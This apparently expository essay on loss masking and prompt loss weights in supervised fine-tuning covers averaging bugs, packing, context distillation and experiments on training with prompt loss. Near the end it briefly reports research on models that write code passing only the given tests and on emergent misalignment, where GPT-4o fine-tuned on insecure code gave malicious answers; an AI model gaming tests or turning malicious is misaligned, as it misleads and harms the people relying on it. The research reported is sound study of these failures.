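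They also measured how much the averaging error affected benchmark scores. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 46,000 demonstrations with OpenRLHF, three times per setting. Fixing the averaging alone raised the mean score from 48.3 to 49.1, which is within the variation between runs. A second bug, in the DeepSpeed library, had a much larger effect. It passed only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimiser (the part of the program that changes the weights) and dropped the rest. Fixing only that bug raised the score from 48.3 to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. The wrong denominator therefore lowered the score by less than a point in this setting, but all the demonstrations were long mathematical solutions, and the effect could be larger in a dataset that mixes very short and very long answers.

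*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a set of open models, traces a performance gap to the same error. Its developers generally summed the token losses instead of averaging them, and in tests on an earlier dataset a learning rate of 0.000005 worked best with the sum. The sum is the same however a batch is split. It also gives every token the same weight in every batch, whereas a token mean gives a token less weight when its batch contains more text.

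*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which uses the same training code, adds that the sum keeps the scale of the loss from fluctuating. That seems wrong, because a batch with twice as many counted tokens has a sum about twice as large.

Averaging the loss over micro-batches of one example is reasonable if the developer wants it. *SPECTRUM* (2026) uses one example per micro-batch, averages each example's loss over its own length, and describes the averaging as an explicit choice.

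### Every answer in a conversation or only the last

The examples so far have each had one demonstration, but a conversation has several answers, and the developer has to choose which of them count toward the loss. For the first Tülu models, Wang and colleagues computed the loss on every answer and masked all the user's messages. Tool output in an agent's conversation is masked in the same way.

One forward pass is enough to train on every answer in a conversation. The attention mask keeps each position from attending to later ones, so the model's predictions for the second answer are the same whether or not a third turn follows. If a conversation has three turns, each with a 100-token user message and a 300-token answer, one pass over its 1,200 tokens trains the model on 900 answer tokens. If only the last answer counts toward the loss, the same pass trains it on 300. To train on all three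 answers with a program that counts only the last, a developer would have to split the conversation into three examples of 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens, and the model would process 2,400 tokens to train on the same 900.

In ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that Wang and colleagues used, the average conversation has 3.2 turns, so counting only each conversation's last answer in the loss would discard more than two thirds of the answers.

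Some recent work still computes the loss on only the final answer in each conversation. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026), which tests ways of compressing the optimiser's memory, does this when fine-tuning on 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data, and *Beyond Distribution Matching* does the same. This makes sense when nobody has checked the earlier answers, or when they come from a weaker model that the developer doesn't want to imitate. It also changes what the model is trained on, because the last answer in a long conversation is often a follow-up or a correction, and the opening reply never counts towards the loss.

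If the loss includes every answer and the program averages within each conversation first, a conversation with ten answers has the same total weight as one with a single answer, so each of the ten has about a tenth of that weight. If the program instead averages over all answer tokens in the batch, an answer's weight depends only on its own length.

A developer can also count only part of an answer in the loss. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* trains a model to put the last three words of a sentence in the right order and then add a tag that marks its answer as verified or not. Each of the 5,000 training prompts appears once with the correct sentence and once with a scrambled one. The loss includes the whole answer and its "Yes" tag when the sentence is correct, but only the "No" tag when it is scrambled, though the model still reads the scrambled sentence.

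Adding the tagged wrong answers to ordinary SFT raised one small model's accuracy from 92% to 93% and another's from 90% to 94%, measured on 2,000 new sentences from Wikipedia. The models also learned to check their answers to some extent: their "Yes" or "No" verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. This is a small test on one artificial task, and the masking follows an earlier method called GenRM. The loss is averaged over all counted tokens, and only the tag of a wrong answer is counted, so a wrong answer weighs much less than a correct one. Averaging within each example first, then across examples, would give them equal weight.

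### Packing several examples into one sequence

Padding wastes computation when examples differ in length. Leaving prompts aside, a batch with the 10-token and the 990-token demonstrations takes up 1,980 positions after padding, and almost half of them are filler. Packing joins several examples end to end in a single sequence, so the same text takes 1,000 positions. IBM Research's *Improving Hugging Face training efficiency through packing with flash attention* reports higher throughput and lower peak memory use without harm to training, with the largest gains on data whose lengths vary widely.

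The ordinary attention mask lets each position attend to everything before it, including unrelated examples in a packed sequence. If the Hamlet pair comes after a question about the capital of France, the model predicts "Shakespeare" with "Paris" in its context. It then trains on contexts that won't occur in use, and it may learn to draw on text unrelated to the user's question. The loss mask can't prevent this because it doesn't hide any tokens from the model. An older version of Hugging Face's training documentation warned of "batch contamination", where neighbouring examples influence one another.

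The attention mask therefore has to block attention from one example to another. Many programs mark the boundaries with position numbers that restart from zero at each example. Hugging Face's *Padding-free training* recommends preparing the boundaries in advance instead, because working them out from position numbers is reliable only for models with standard attention. Some newer models, such as Qwen3-Next, have linear attention, which carries a running summary through the sequence. That summary has to be reset at each boundary to keep information from one example out of the next.

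Two packed sequences of equal length can still have very different numbers of tokens counted in the loss if one contains longer prompts, so the choice of denominator still matters after packing. A program that averages over conversations, as in the second stage of *Nemotron 3 Super*, also needs to know where each conversation starts and ends in the packed sequence to compute the loss.

### Common faults in the mask

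Some programs find the demonstration by searching the token list for the marker that opens the model's turn. This works if the marker is a single special token. If it is ordinary text, such as "Answer:" on a new line, the tokeniser may merge its first character with the line break before it. The marker then has different token numbers inside the conversation than on its own, and the search fails. Depending on the code, the program then either masks the whole example or includes the whole prompt in the loss. It is safer to have the chat template record which parts the model wrote. Hugging Face's trainer uses this method, but the template has to contain keywords that mark the start and end of the model's text. The trainer adds them automatically only for model families it supports.

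Truncation can remove the whole demonstration from an example. *Beyond Distribution Matching* truncates 61,135 examples to 2,048 tokens, which leaves 61,095 with an answer to train on. Losing 40 examples hardly matters, but a dataset with long documents in its prompts could lose many more. An example with no counted tokens adds nothing to the sum or the count in a token mean over the whole batch. If the program averages that example separately, it divides by zero, and the invalid result can spoil the whole training step. Examples that lose only the end of their answer are harder to notice, because they still count toward the loss even though their end marker is gone.

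A chat template can also leave out the end marker after the model's last message, or put it just outside the text marked as the model's. Either way, the loss doesn't include the marker, so the model may keep writing after its answer is complete. A developer can catch all of these faults before training by converting the tokens that count toward the loss in a few examples back into text and reading them. For the Hamlet pair, the result should be "Shakespeare." followed by the end marker.

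### Defaults in current libraries

The main default is now to average the loss over all the loss tokens in a step. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* explains that Transformers divides by the number of prediction targets in all the micro-batches. A custom loss function has to use that count explicitly. Otherwise the program divides by the number of micro-batches, and the old error can return. Hugging Face's SFT trainer, in version 1.12.0 of its TRL library, also combines token counts across GPUs by default. The training service Fireworks AI also divides by the total number of loss tokens, with the option to divide by the number of sequences instead.

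By default, the same version of Hugging Face's trainer leaves packing off and cuts every example to its first 1,024 tokens. That is half the limit in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, and a developer with long prompts or answers has to raise it. With packing on, the default strategy keeps examples whole if they fit and cuts off whatever exceeds the limit. Another setting splits long examples instead, which can put the second half of an answer in a sequence without its prompt.

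Whether the loss includes the prompt depends on how the developer stores the data. If each example has separate fields for the prompt and the demonstration, the trainer masks the prompt by default. If each example is a single list of chat messages, the trainer computes the loss on the whole conversation, including the user's messages, unless the developer chooses to train on the assistant's messages only. The default settings can therefore produce different models from the same conversations, and the model trained on lists of chat messages also learns to write the user's side.

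## Why the prompt is left out of the loss

Many developers mask the prompt on purpose, whatever their library does by default. This seems wasteful, because a model learns nothing directly from a masked token, and in some datasets most tokens are prompt tokens. Developers usually give three reasons, each partly right: a deployed model never has to write prompts, nobody picked the prompts as examples of good writing, and long prompts would outweigh short answers in the loss.

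### Splitting the likelihood of a pair

Without a mask, as the derivation of the loss showed, training raises the log-probability of the prompt $x$ and the demonstration $y$ together, which is a sum of two terms:

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves out the loss term for the prompt and keeps the term for the answer, which measures how well the model answers. If a developer only cares about answers, it seems obvious to train only on the answer term.

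The equation doesn't show that the first term is harmful, though. Suppose a network used one set of weights to predict prompts and a separate set to predict answers. The gradient of $\log p(x)$ would then be zero for every weight in the second set, so the model would give the same answers with or without a loss on the prompt. The two losses also lead to the same answers if the network can fit any distribution and has unlimited data, because the true probabilities are then optimal for both terms.

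A real language model uses the same weights for both terms and has a limited number of demonstrations. Without a mask, each training step follows the sum of two gradients:

$$\nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

If the gradients from the prompt and the answer point in similar directions, learning to predict prompts also improves the answers. If they are unrelated, the prompt gradient adds noise, and if they conflict, it makes the answers worse. The case for masking the prompt therefore depends on how the two gradients interact in practice, which can't be determined from the equation alone.

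### Text the deployed model never has to write

In a chat service, users, developers and other programs supply everything except the answer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, therefore advises developers to compute the loss only on segments they expect the model to generate, and to mask the rest.

*What Broke & Why* applies the same idea to agents. When a model calls a search engine, the program inserts the results into the conversation, and the guide tells developers to mask them because the model didn't write them. That rule is exact in reinforcement learning, but in SFT the model didn't write the demonstrations either. The choice of what to mask in SFT depends instead on which tokens the model will have to write once it is in use.

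But a training task can be useful even if nobody needs the model to perform it. Few people want a base model to write random web pages. Developers train it to predict web pages because it can't do that well without learning grammar, facts and the structure of arguments. Similarly, learning to predict users' questions might make a model better at understanding them. The loss on the answer already trains the weights that process the prompt, but a loss on the prompt would add many more training targets.

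For a pretrained model, the gain in general language ability from training on prompts is probably small. InstructGPT's 12,725 training prompts averaged 408 tokens, or about 5.2 million in total, while GPT-3 was pretrained on about 300 billion. Training on the prompts could still have taught it something more specific, such as how customers phrase their requests. The objection is stronger when prompts are unlike anything in the pretraining data, as with a hospital's internal records or an obscure programming language.

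Some early evidence suggests that a pretrained model can make good use of a text without a loss on it. Khandelwal, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Efficient Text Summarization Using a Single Pre-Trained Transformer*, fine-tuned a small language model on about 3,000 news articles with summaries and computed the loss only on the summaries. The model scored 13.1 on ROUGE-2, which measures how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary. A pretrained model with separate networks for reading and writing scored 2.3, and its summaries included made-up facts. The weights connecting its two networks had not been pretrained. The study compared architectures rather than losses, so a loss on the articles might have helped the first model even more.

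Some models have to write prompts, such as a model that simulates a customer to test a company's chatbot or one that suggests follow-up questions. Raschka recommends computing the loss on the full sequence for dialogue models that have to write either side of a conversation.

*What Broke & Why* describes the gradients from unmasked tool output as nonsense. That seems too strong for SFT, because predicting what a command will return is an ordinary prediction task and could teach a model how its tools behave. But the model may also learn to invent a search result instead of waiting for the real one.

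### Text nobody chose as an example

OpenAI told its contractors to write helpful and truthful answers, but it could not control what customers typed. According to Ouyang and colleagues, labelers marked 5.1% of the SFT training prompts as ambiguous and 0.9% as containing sensitive content. A loss on the prompts would train the model to write ambiguous requests and repeat users' spelling mistakes and false assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that the model may memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them.

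Memorised prompts could also be a privacy problem. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts with personal information from the training set so that the models wouldn't learn customers' details. That precaution matters most if the loss includes the prompt, but it also makes sense when the prompt is masked, because a demonstration can repeat a name or an address from the prompt.

There are good objections to this reason. The role markers identify whose turn it is, so the model can learn that users misspell words without misspelling its own answers. The model will also receive badly written prompts in use, and learning to predict them may help it interpret them. Prompts can also contain good writing. Many of InstructGPT's prompts included worked examples, each with a question and an answer that a contractor had written. Masking the whole prompt excludes those answers from the loss, although they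 are much like the demonstrations.

A mask also only partly protects a model from bad text, because the model still takes that text as input. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) tested this in pretraining by replacing about a tenth of the training tokens in a predictable way, which made the resulting models worse. Masking the loss at exactly the replaced positions undid none of the damage. One model ended up slightly worse than without the mask, and the other was about the same.

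Instead of masking the replaced tokens, the researchers also tried keeping the loss on them and labeling them as unreliable whenever the model read them. That undid about 40% of the damage, so much of the damage evidently came from reading the bad tokens rather than predicting them. Prompts are different because a deployed model has to read messy ones anyway, so there is no reason to shield it from them in training. But a developer worried about prompt quality should clean or filter the prompts, since a loss mask won't stop them from influencing the model.

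### Prompt lengths in InstructGPT

The longer an unmasked prompt is relative to its answer, the more it would count in the loss. In Raschka's example of a 1,000-token prompt with a 50-token answer, the prompt would account for about 95% of the terms in the loss. Prompts made up almost as large a share of the tokens in InstructGPT's data. Ouyang and colleagues report average lengths separately for prompts from contractors and from customers, and the table below adds the share of the loss that would fall on prompt tokens, by token count. The last two columns show this share with a prompt loss weight of 0.1 or 0.01, which multiplies the loss on each prompt token.

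| Source of prompt | Mean prompt length | Mean demonstration length | Prompt share, weight 1 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 437 | 38 | 92% | 53% | 10% |
| Customers | 153 | 88 | 63% | 15% | 2% |
| All pairs | 407 | 43 | 90% | 48% | 9% |

The contractors' prompts were long largely because they included worked examples. One instruction could yield several training prompts, so the same example could appear in more than one of them, and without a mask the model would train on it each time. By contrast, half of the contractors' demonstrations had 18 tokens or fewer.

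These figures are hypothetical, because Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether they masked the prompt during SFT, though they do report the number of passes over the data, the learning rates, the batch sizes and how they chose the final model. So InstructGPT isn't evidence for or against masking.

A simple calculation shows how much a majority of prompt tokens could matter. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$. Each demonstration token has a loss of $(w-1)^2$, so the best value for answers is 1, while each prompt token has a loss of $w^2$, so the best value for prompts is 0. With the contractors' average lengths, the total is

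$$38\,(w-1)^2 + 437\,w^2$$

which is lowest at $w = 38/475 = 0.08$. The prompts would win almost completely. If prompts and answers both favoured $w = 1$, the prompts would do no harm however long they were. Length only multiplies whatever conflict or agreement there is between the two gradients.

The prompt's share of the tokens is also only a rough guide to its share of the gradient. In the Hamlet example, four of the seven predictions were for prompt tokens, but they made up 91% of the loss because the question was hard to guess. In a prompt with ten worked examples in the same format, much of the text may be easy to predict by the end, so its gradients would be small. The token count would then overstate the prompt's share of the gradient.

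When long prompts dominate the loss, it makes sense to give them less weight, but not necessarily zero. With a prompt loss weight of 0.01, prompt tokens would make up only about 9% of InstructGPT's loss. A developer could also average the loss over prompts and demonstrations separately, then choose how much each average counts. Masking is the simplest solution and needs no extra setting to tune, but prompt length alone isn't a reason to choose it over these alternatives.

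### Fewer tokens to learn from

Masking the prompts removes more training targets when the prompts are long relative to the responses. At the average lengths above, InstructGPT's training demonstrations came to only about 0.55 million tokens, and Ouyang and colleagues trained on them 16 times. A model with 175 billion weights can easily memorise that much text. A loss on the prompts would have provided about ten times as many targets. Having to predict the prompts as well would have left the model less free to fit the exact wording of the demonstrations.

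That is the main argument for using a loss on the prompt to guard against overfitting. It assumes that the model doesn't memorise the prompts too, though that is quite possible after 16 passes. Other methods can also keep the weights tied to general language. To train the SFT models they used as the starting point for reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues made only two passes over the demonstrations and mixed in 10% pretraining data. Pretraining text is far more varied than a few thousand prompts, many of which contain the same examples.

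Overfitting is also not always as bad as it looks. InstructGPT's SFT models began to overfit after one pass over the training data, with rising loss on unseen demonstrations, but further passes still improved both their scores from the reward model and their ratings from human labelers. A loss on the prompt that kept the validation loss low might therefore have solved a problem that users didn't notice. Whether it improves the answers has to be tested by experiment.

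### How masking became the convention

Older models for translation and summarisation didn't need to mask the input out of the loss. They usually had an encoder, which read the input, and a decoder, which wrote the output. The encoder made no next-token predictions, so the loss covered only the output, $\log p(y \mid x)$. Researchers had to choose whether to include the prompt in the loss only when they began to use a single network to read the input and write the output.

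In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018), Liu, Saleh and colleagues trained models to write the opening of a Wikipedia article from its title and source documents. They trained their encoder-decoder models to predict only the output. For their new model, they removed the encoder, joined the input and output with a separator token, and trained it to predict the whole sequence, like any language model. Inputs had up to 11,000 tokens in the largest experiments, and outputs usually had fewer than 500, so more than 95% of the loss could come from the input.

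"Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences" deliberately included the input in the loss. The paper suggests that an encoder and a decoder each had to learn the same things about English separately, and that a single network would be easier to train. Its encoder-decoder failed to learn from inputs of 2,000 tokens, while the single network kept improving up to 4,000, where it ran out of memory. Since the architecture and the loss changed at the same time, it isn't clear how much the loss on the input contributed. These models also had no pretraining, so the source documents were a large part of the English they were trained on. A model already pretrained on trillions of tokens has much less to gain from a loss on the input.

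The first GPT model, also from 2018, did have pretraining, and it kept a loss on the input during fine-tuning. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues fine-tuned it to classify text, for instance to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They added the language-modelling loss on the input, multiplied by 0.5, to the loss on the correct label. They report that this helped the model generalise and sped up training.

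Radford and colleagues' own comparison is less clear. The extra loss helped on four of eight tasks and hurt on the other four, and the average score was 74.7 with it and 75.0 without it. They conclude that larger datasets benefit and smaller ones don't, but RTE, with only 2,490 examples, was among the tasks that improved. Their model also output a single label from an added layer rather than a written answer, so the results may not carry over to SFT on demonstrations.

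Two 2019 papers on summarising news with a single network made opposite choices about whether to include the article in the loss. De Oliveira and Láinez Rodrigo (2019), in *Repurposing Decoder-Transformer Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, followed Liu and colleagues and included both the article and the summary. They cut articles to 400 tokens and summaries to 100, so about 80% of the loss could fall on the article. But they compared the model's loss on the summary alone when choosing among five summaries of the same article.

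Khandelwal and colleagues left the article out of the loss because encoder-decoder models do the same and because adding a loss on the article didn't improve performance. They give no figures for the second reason. This is an early practical case for the convention, and it is more modest than later ones because they claimed only that a loss on the input didn't help, not that it was harmful.

By 2023, developers of chat models were describing the mask as a routine detail. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report that they set the loss on the user's prompt tokens to zero and trained only on the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a model, both trained with the user's messages masked. For the version that answers directly, the developers compute the loss on every answer in a conversation. For the version that reasons first, they compute it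 only on the last answer and its reasoning, so they turn each conversation into up to five examples that end at different answers.

Not every model follows this convention. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one called LLaDA, whose SFT stage hides only tokens in the demonstration, so the model never has to predict the prompt. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes its successor, whose SFT stage goes back to the pretraining procedure and may hide any token, including those in the prompt. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so comparing them can't show which choice works better.

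### The masked prompt as a condition

A mask stops the model from learning to write the prompt, but the prompt still affects what the model learns from the demonstration. The clearest way to show this is to change the prompt while keeping the demonstration and the mask the same.

Context distillation does this by removing an instruction. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, started with a base model that behaved like a helpful assistant when given a long prefix of sample conversations. They then trained it to behave the same way without the prefix. In the version with sampled answers, a developer gives the model an instruction $c$ and a prompt $x$, samples an answer $y$, deletes the instruction, and fine-tunes the model on the pair $(x, y)$. If $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the one in training, the average loss is

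$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid c, x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c, x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the original model's answers, which training can't change. The second is zero when the new model answers without the instruction exactly as the old one did with it.

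If the developer forgets to delete the instruction, the model trains on demonstrations drawn from its own probabilities for that same context, so the gradient averages out to zero and the model learns nothing systematic. Suppose the instruction asks for short answers, and the model gives one with a probability of 0.9 when the instruction is in its prompt and 0.2 when it isn't. If the instruction stays in the training prompt, the average gradient on the choice of a short answer is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Deleting it changes only text that has no loss, but the average gradient becomes 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, a strong push towards short answers.

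Touvron and colleagues used context distillation to make Llama 2 safer. They put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before risky prompts, collected the answers, and trained the model on them with the sentence removed from the prompts. They kept a new answer only when a reward model scored it higher than the original.

Inoculation prompting works in the opposite direction. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for an unwanted trait the demonstrations show, then removes the instruction when the model is used. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt during training said that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model later wrote in capitals but mostly in English without that prompt.

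The size of the gradient is again the likely explanation. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes Spanish words probable, so they produce little gradient. The capital letters are still improbable, so the model learns to write them whatever the prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar effect with code that passes only the given tests. Models trained on such code produced less of it afterwards if the training prompts had included a request for it.

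Changing the prompts in the training data can affect behaviour far beyond the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared. The model learned different things from the same code, which looks like sabotage after the first kind of request but is an honest answer to the second.

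A developer can't treat masked text as harmless, because the model still conditions on it. A system text left in every training prompt by accident, for example, may tie the new behaviour to that text, so that the model behaves differently without it. Singh and colleagues faced a version of this problem, since the borrowed reasoning in their training prompts is never available in use. None of this shows that masking is the better choice. The model conditions on an unmasked prompt too, and it would soon predict a fixed instruction at the start of every example nearly perfectly, leaving almost no loss on that text.

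### What a chat model writes in an empty user turn

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Magpie* that chat models are very good at writing user requests, which would be surprising if they had trained only on answers. They gave Llama-3-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, only the markers that open a user's turn. The model continued with a plausible user request, then ended the turn. The researchers put the request into a normal prompt, sampled an answer, and repeated this until they had about four million request-answer pairs.

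They selected 300,000 of these pairs and fine-tuned the Llama 3 base model on them. The resulting model did about as well on some chat benchmarks as Meta's own chat model, which had much more extensive training. So the requests were grammatical, varied and realistic enough to serve as training prompts.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own report, describes an SFT stage that masks the loss on prompt tokens, so the model's ability to write users' messages must have come from elsewhere. There are several possible sources. The base model was trained on an enormous number of questions and requests from the web, and masking does not directly train it to forget them. In the terms of the earlier derivation, the implied target for a masked token is whatever the model already predicts. SFT also taught the model to use the markers around a user's turn, since the answer depends on the text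 between them. In Llama 3's template, the same marker ends both users' messages and answers, so a model that has learned to end its own turn may well end the user's turn too.

Magpie therefore shows that masking doesn't remove a model's ability to write prompts. The mask may still have had an effect, because Magpie had no matching model trained with a loss on the prompts to compare against. Such a model might write requests closer to those in Meta's SFT data, or repeat some of them word for word. Magpie also can't show where a particular request came from, since a sampled question about Python might resemble a masked training prompt, a forum post from pretraining, or both.

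To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to fine-tune the same base model twice on the same pairs, once with the mask and once without, and compare the two models' losses on training prompts and on new ones. If the unmasked model had a much lower loss only on the training prompts, it would have memorised them. If its loss were also lower on new prompts, it would have learned something general about what users ask. The researcher would still have to test the answers separately, because a model can get better at predicting questions without getting better at answering them.

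## Experiments that train on the prompt as well

Three studies from 2024 and 2025 tested the case for masking by fine-tuning the same models on the same pairs with different amounts of loss on the prompt. The setting they varied is the prompt loss weight, written $w$ below. Full masking sets it to 0, and ordinary language modelling sets it to 1:

$$L_w = -\frac{1}{Z}\Big(w\sum_{\text{prompt}} \log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}) + \sum_{\text{demonstration}} \log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})\Big)$$

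In the Hamlet pair, the prompt losses sum to 10.13 and the demonstration losses to 1.02. With a prompt weight of $w = 0.01$, the prompt adds 0.10 to the total loss. With $w = 0.1$, it adds 1.01, about as much as the demonstration.

If a program sets the denominator $Z$ to the number of tokens with a nonzero weight, it divides the Hamlet total by 3 when $w = 0$ and by 7 when $w = 0.01$, so even a tiny loss on the prompt cuts the weight of "Shakespeare" from 1/3 to 1/7. AdamW, a common optimiser for fine-tuning, mostly cancels such changes of scale, because it divides each parameter's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. But the prompt and the demonstration then share a step of roughly fixed size. A loss on the prompt can therefore slow down learning from the demonstrations even if the model learns nothing from it, and a lower learning rate might have the same effect.

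### The setting that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's fine-tuning service used to let customers choose the prompt weight $w$, with a default of 0.01. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, quote OpenAI's explanation that the setting "can add a stabilizing effect to training when completions are short". OpenAI also advised customers to lower the weight when prompts were extremely long. It removed the setting in early January 2024, when it retired that version of its fine-tuning interface. Huerta-Enochian and Ko could not find out why OpenAI removed the setting.

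They also found no study that had tested OpenAI's explanation. The few papers that mentioned the setting differed on the best value. The Self-Instruct paper, which introduced a method for generating training data, reported its best results with 0, while Wutschitz and colleagues (2023) got better results with 0.5 than with 0.1 on next-sentence prediction.

### Sixty runs on the Alpaca recipe

To test the setting, Huerta-Enochian and Ko repeated the training of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford, with ten prompt loss weights from 0 to 1, six of them below 0.1. They trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 on three datasets, for a total of 60 runs, and scored each run on 13 benchmarks. The average demonstration is 3.27 times as long as the prompt in the original Alpaca data, 7.83 times as long in a cleaned version, and 0.08 times as long in a version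 with short demonstrations.

Only the dataset with short demonstrations showed a statistically significant effect. For that dataset, the researchers rescaled each benchmark's scores to run from 0 to 1, raised $w$ to the power 0.301 to spread out the small values, and fitted a parabola. The parabola peaks at 0.652 on the transformed scale, or $w = 0.652^{1/0.301} \approx 0.24$. For the other two datasets, the statistical model did not fit properly, and simpler versions showed no significant relationship either.

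The value of 0.24 is a compromise between tasks with different best weights. On four multiple-choice or short-answer benchmarks, the best weights were between 0.01 and 0.1. On three others, including AlpacaEval and PandaLM, where a language model judges long answers, scores kept rising until $w$ was close to 1. Results on the six translation benchmarks were too noisy to show a pattern. The rescaling hides a large difference in the size of the effects. Changing $w$ moved the long-answer scores by around 20 percentage points, but the multiple-choice and short-answer scores by less than 2.

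The short demonstrations have a more serious problem. Huerta-Enochian and Ko created them by reversing existing pairs, so the prompt contains an answer written by an AI and asks the model to guess the question. For example, one prompt contains a reply explaining that South Korea's president changes every five years, and the demonstration is "Who is the President of South Korea?" With full masking, the model mostly trains on writing short questions, while a loss on the prompt also trains it on the original answers.

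That could explain much of the 20-point gain on long answers, because those answers are similar to the ones AlpacaEval and PandaLM test. A dataset of film reviews with one-word labels also has short demonstrations, but training on the reviews wouldn't give the model practice at answering requests. So the result is weak evidence about naturally short demonstrations.

In a follow-up, the researchers added Llama 3 8B and two more datasets, UltraFeedback and Databricks Dolly, with ratios of 1.77 and 0.83. When they reversed these pairs too, they saw the same curve. With the original pairs, scores seemed to rise slightly with $w$, but the researchers judged this by eye.

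### Stability or regularisation

OpenAI said that a small loss on the prompt stabilises training. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tested this by measuring how much the training loss fluctuated within windows of five steps, relative to its average. Raising $w$ slightly above 0 made the loss fluctuate more. The loss was steadiest at $w = 1$, where scores on the four short-answer and multiple-choice benchmarks were already falling. The fluctuations were similar at 0 and 0.01, but the scores were clearly better at 0.01. Stability is therefore unlikely to be the reason for the gains.

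They suggest regularisation instead, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. For small nonzero values of $w$, the trained weights stayed closer to the base model's than with full masking or values above 0.1. To test for memorisation, they gave the trained models 10,000 prompts from the training set and compared the outputs with the demonstrations using BLEU, which scores the overlap of word sequences from 0 to 100. BLEU was near 80 up to about $w = 0.1$ and fell at higher values.

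So they propose that small weights preserve the base model and large weights reduce memorisation. This fits the benchmarks reasonably well. Memorisation alone couldn't explain the gains at weights between 0.01 and 0.1, since memorisation hardly changed in that range. A comparison on unseen pairs would make the BLEU scores easier to interpret, because a model may be able to guess a question from its answer without having memorised it.

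If a loss on the prompt is a form of regularisation, other forms should work too. The researchers tried four of them with $w$ at 0 and 1: shrinking the weights during training (weight decay), penalising distance from the base model's weights, randomly switching off parts of the attention (dropout), and moving a little of the target probability to wrong tokens (label smoothing). Fractional prompt loss weights scored highest on the rescaled scores, with 0.855 against 0.812 for the best alternative on Llama 1, and 0.894 against 0.837 on Llama 2.

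The plain averages of the scores were almost the same. The prompt loss weight scored 0.506 on Llama 1, compared with 0.507 for weight decay, and 0.537 on Llama 2, compared with 0.541 for dropout. Huerta-Enochian and Ko prefer the rescaled scores because rescaling gives a one-point difference on a multiple-choice test as much influence as a ten-point difference on AlpacaEval if each spans half of its benchmark's range. But with a single random seed, rescaling also magnifies noise on benchmarks where scores barely change.

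### Instruction modelling

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compare only the two extremes. Their method, instruction modelling, applies the full loss to the user's text and the demonstration, but not to the chat template's markers. Most of their runs start from Llama 2 7B. They scored the models on 18 conventional tasks and on chat benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 1.0, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The table shows the AlpacaEval win rates and the mean score over the 18 tasks.

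| Dataset | Examples | Prompt length ÷ demonstration length | AlpacaEval, masked | AlpacaEval, unmasked | Task mean, masked | Task mean, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 26.3 | 4.42 | 9.78 | 47.18 | 47.84 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 5.9 | 5.12 | 10.10 | 48.21 | 48.70 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 3.3 | 36.20 | 44.15 | 48.28 | 49.15 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 0.64 | 13.42 | 15.11 | 46.58 | 48.95 |
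| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 0.57 | 16.29 | 19.52 | 45.29 | 47.47 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 0.30 | 21.54 | 30.77 | 45.54 | 48.00 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 0.09 | 33.06 | 32.94 | 48.79 | 49.60 |

The win rate more than doubled on Less MMLU Chat but didn't improve on LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen, mostly long answers. Shi and colleagues conclude that training on the prompt as well helps most when prompts are long and demonstrations short. They also drew samples of 1,000 to 35,000 examples from the Tülu 2 data, always with prompts about ten times as long as demonstrations, and found that the gain on AlpacaEval was larger for smaller samples.

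Counting tokens connects these two factors. Less MMLU Chat has more than ten times as many examples as LIMA, but its demonstrations average only 8 tokens, so the masked loss covers about 110,000 tokens. Including the prompts would add 2.9 million. LIMA's demonstrations total about 456,000 tokens and its prompts would add only 43,000, so a loss on the prompt can hardly change what a model learns from LIMA. But token counts don't explain why Alpagasus Dolly 9k had the largest gain in percentage points, since its demonstrations are more than three times as long as its prompts.

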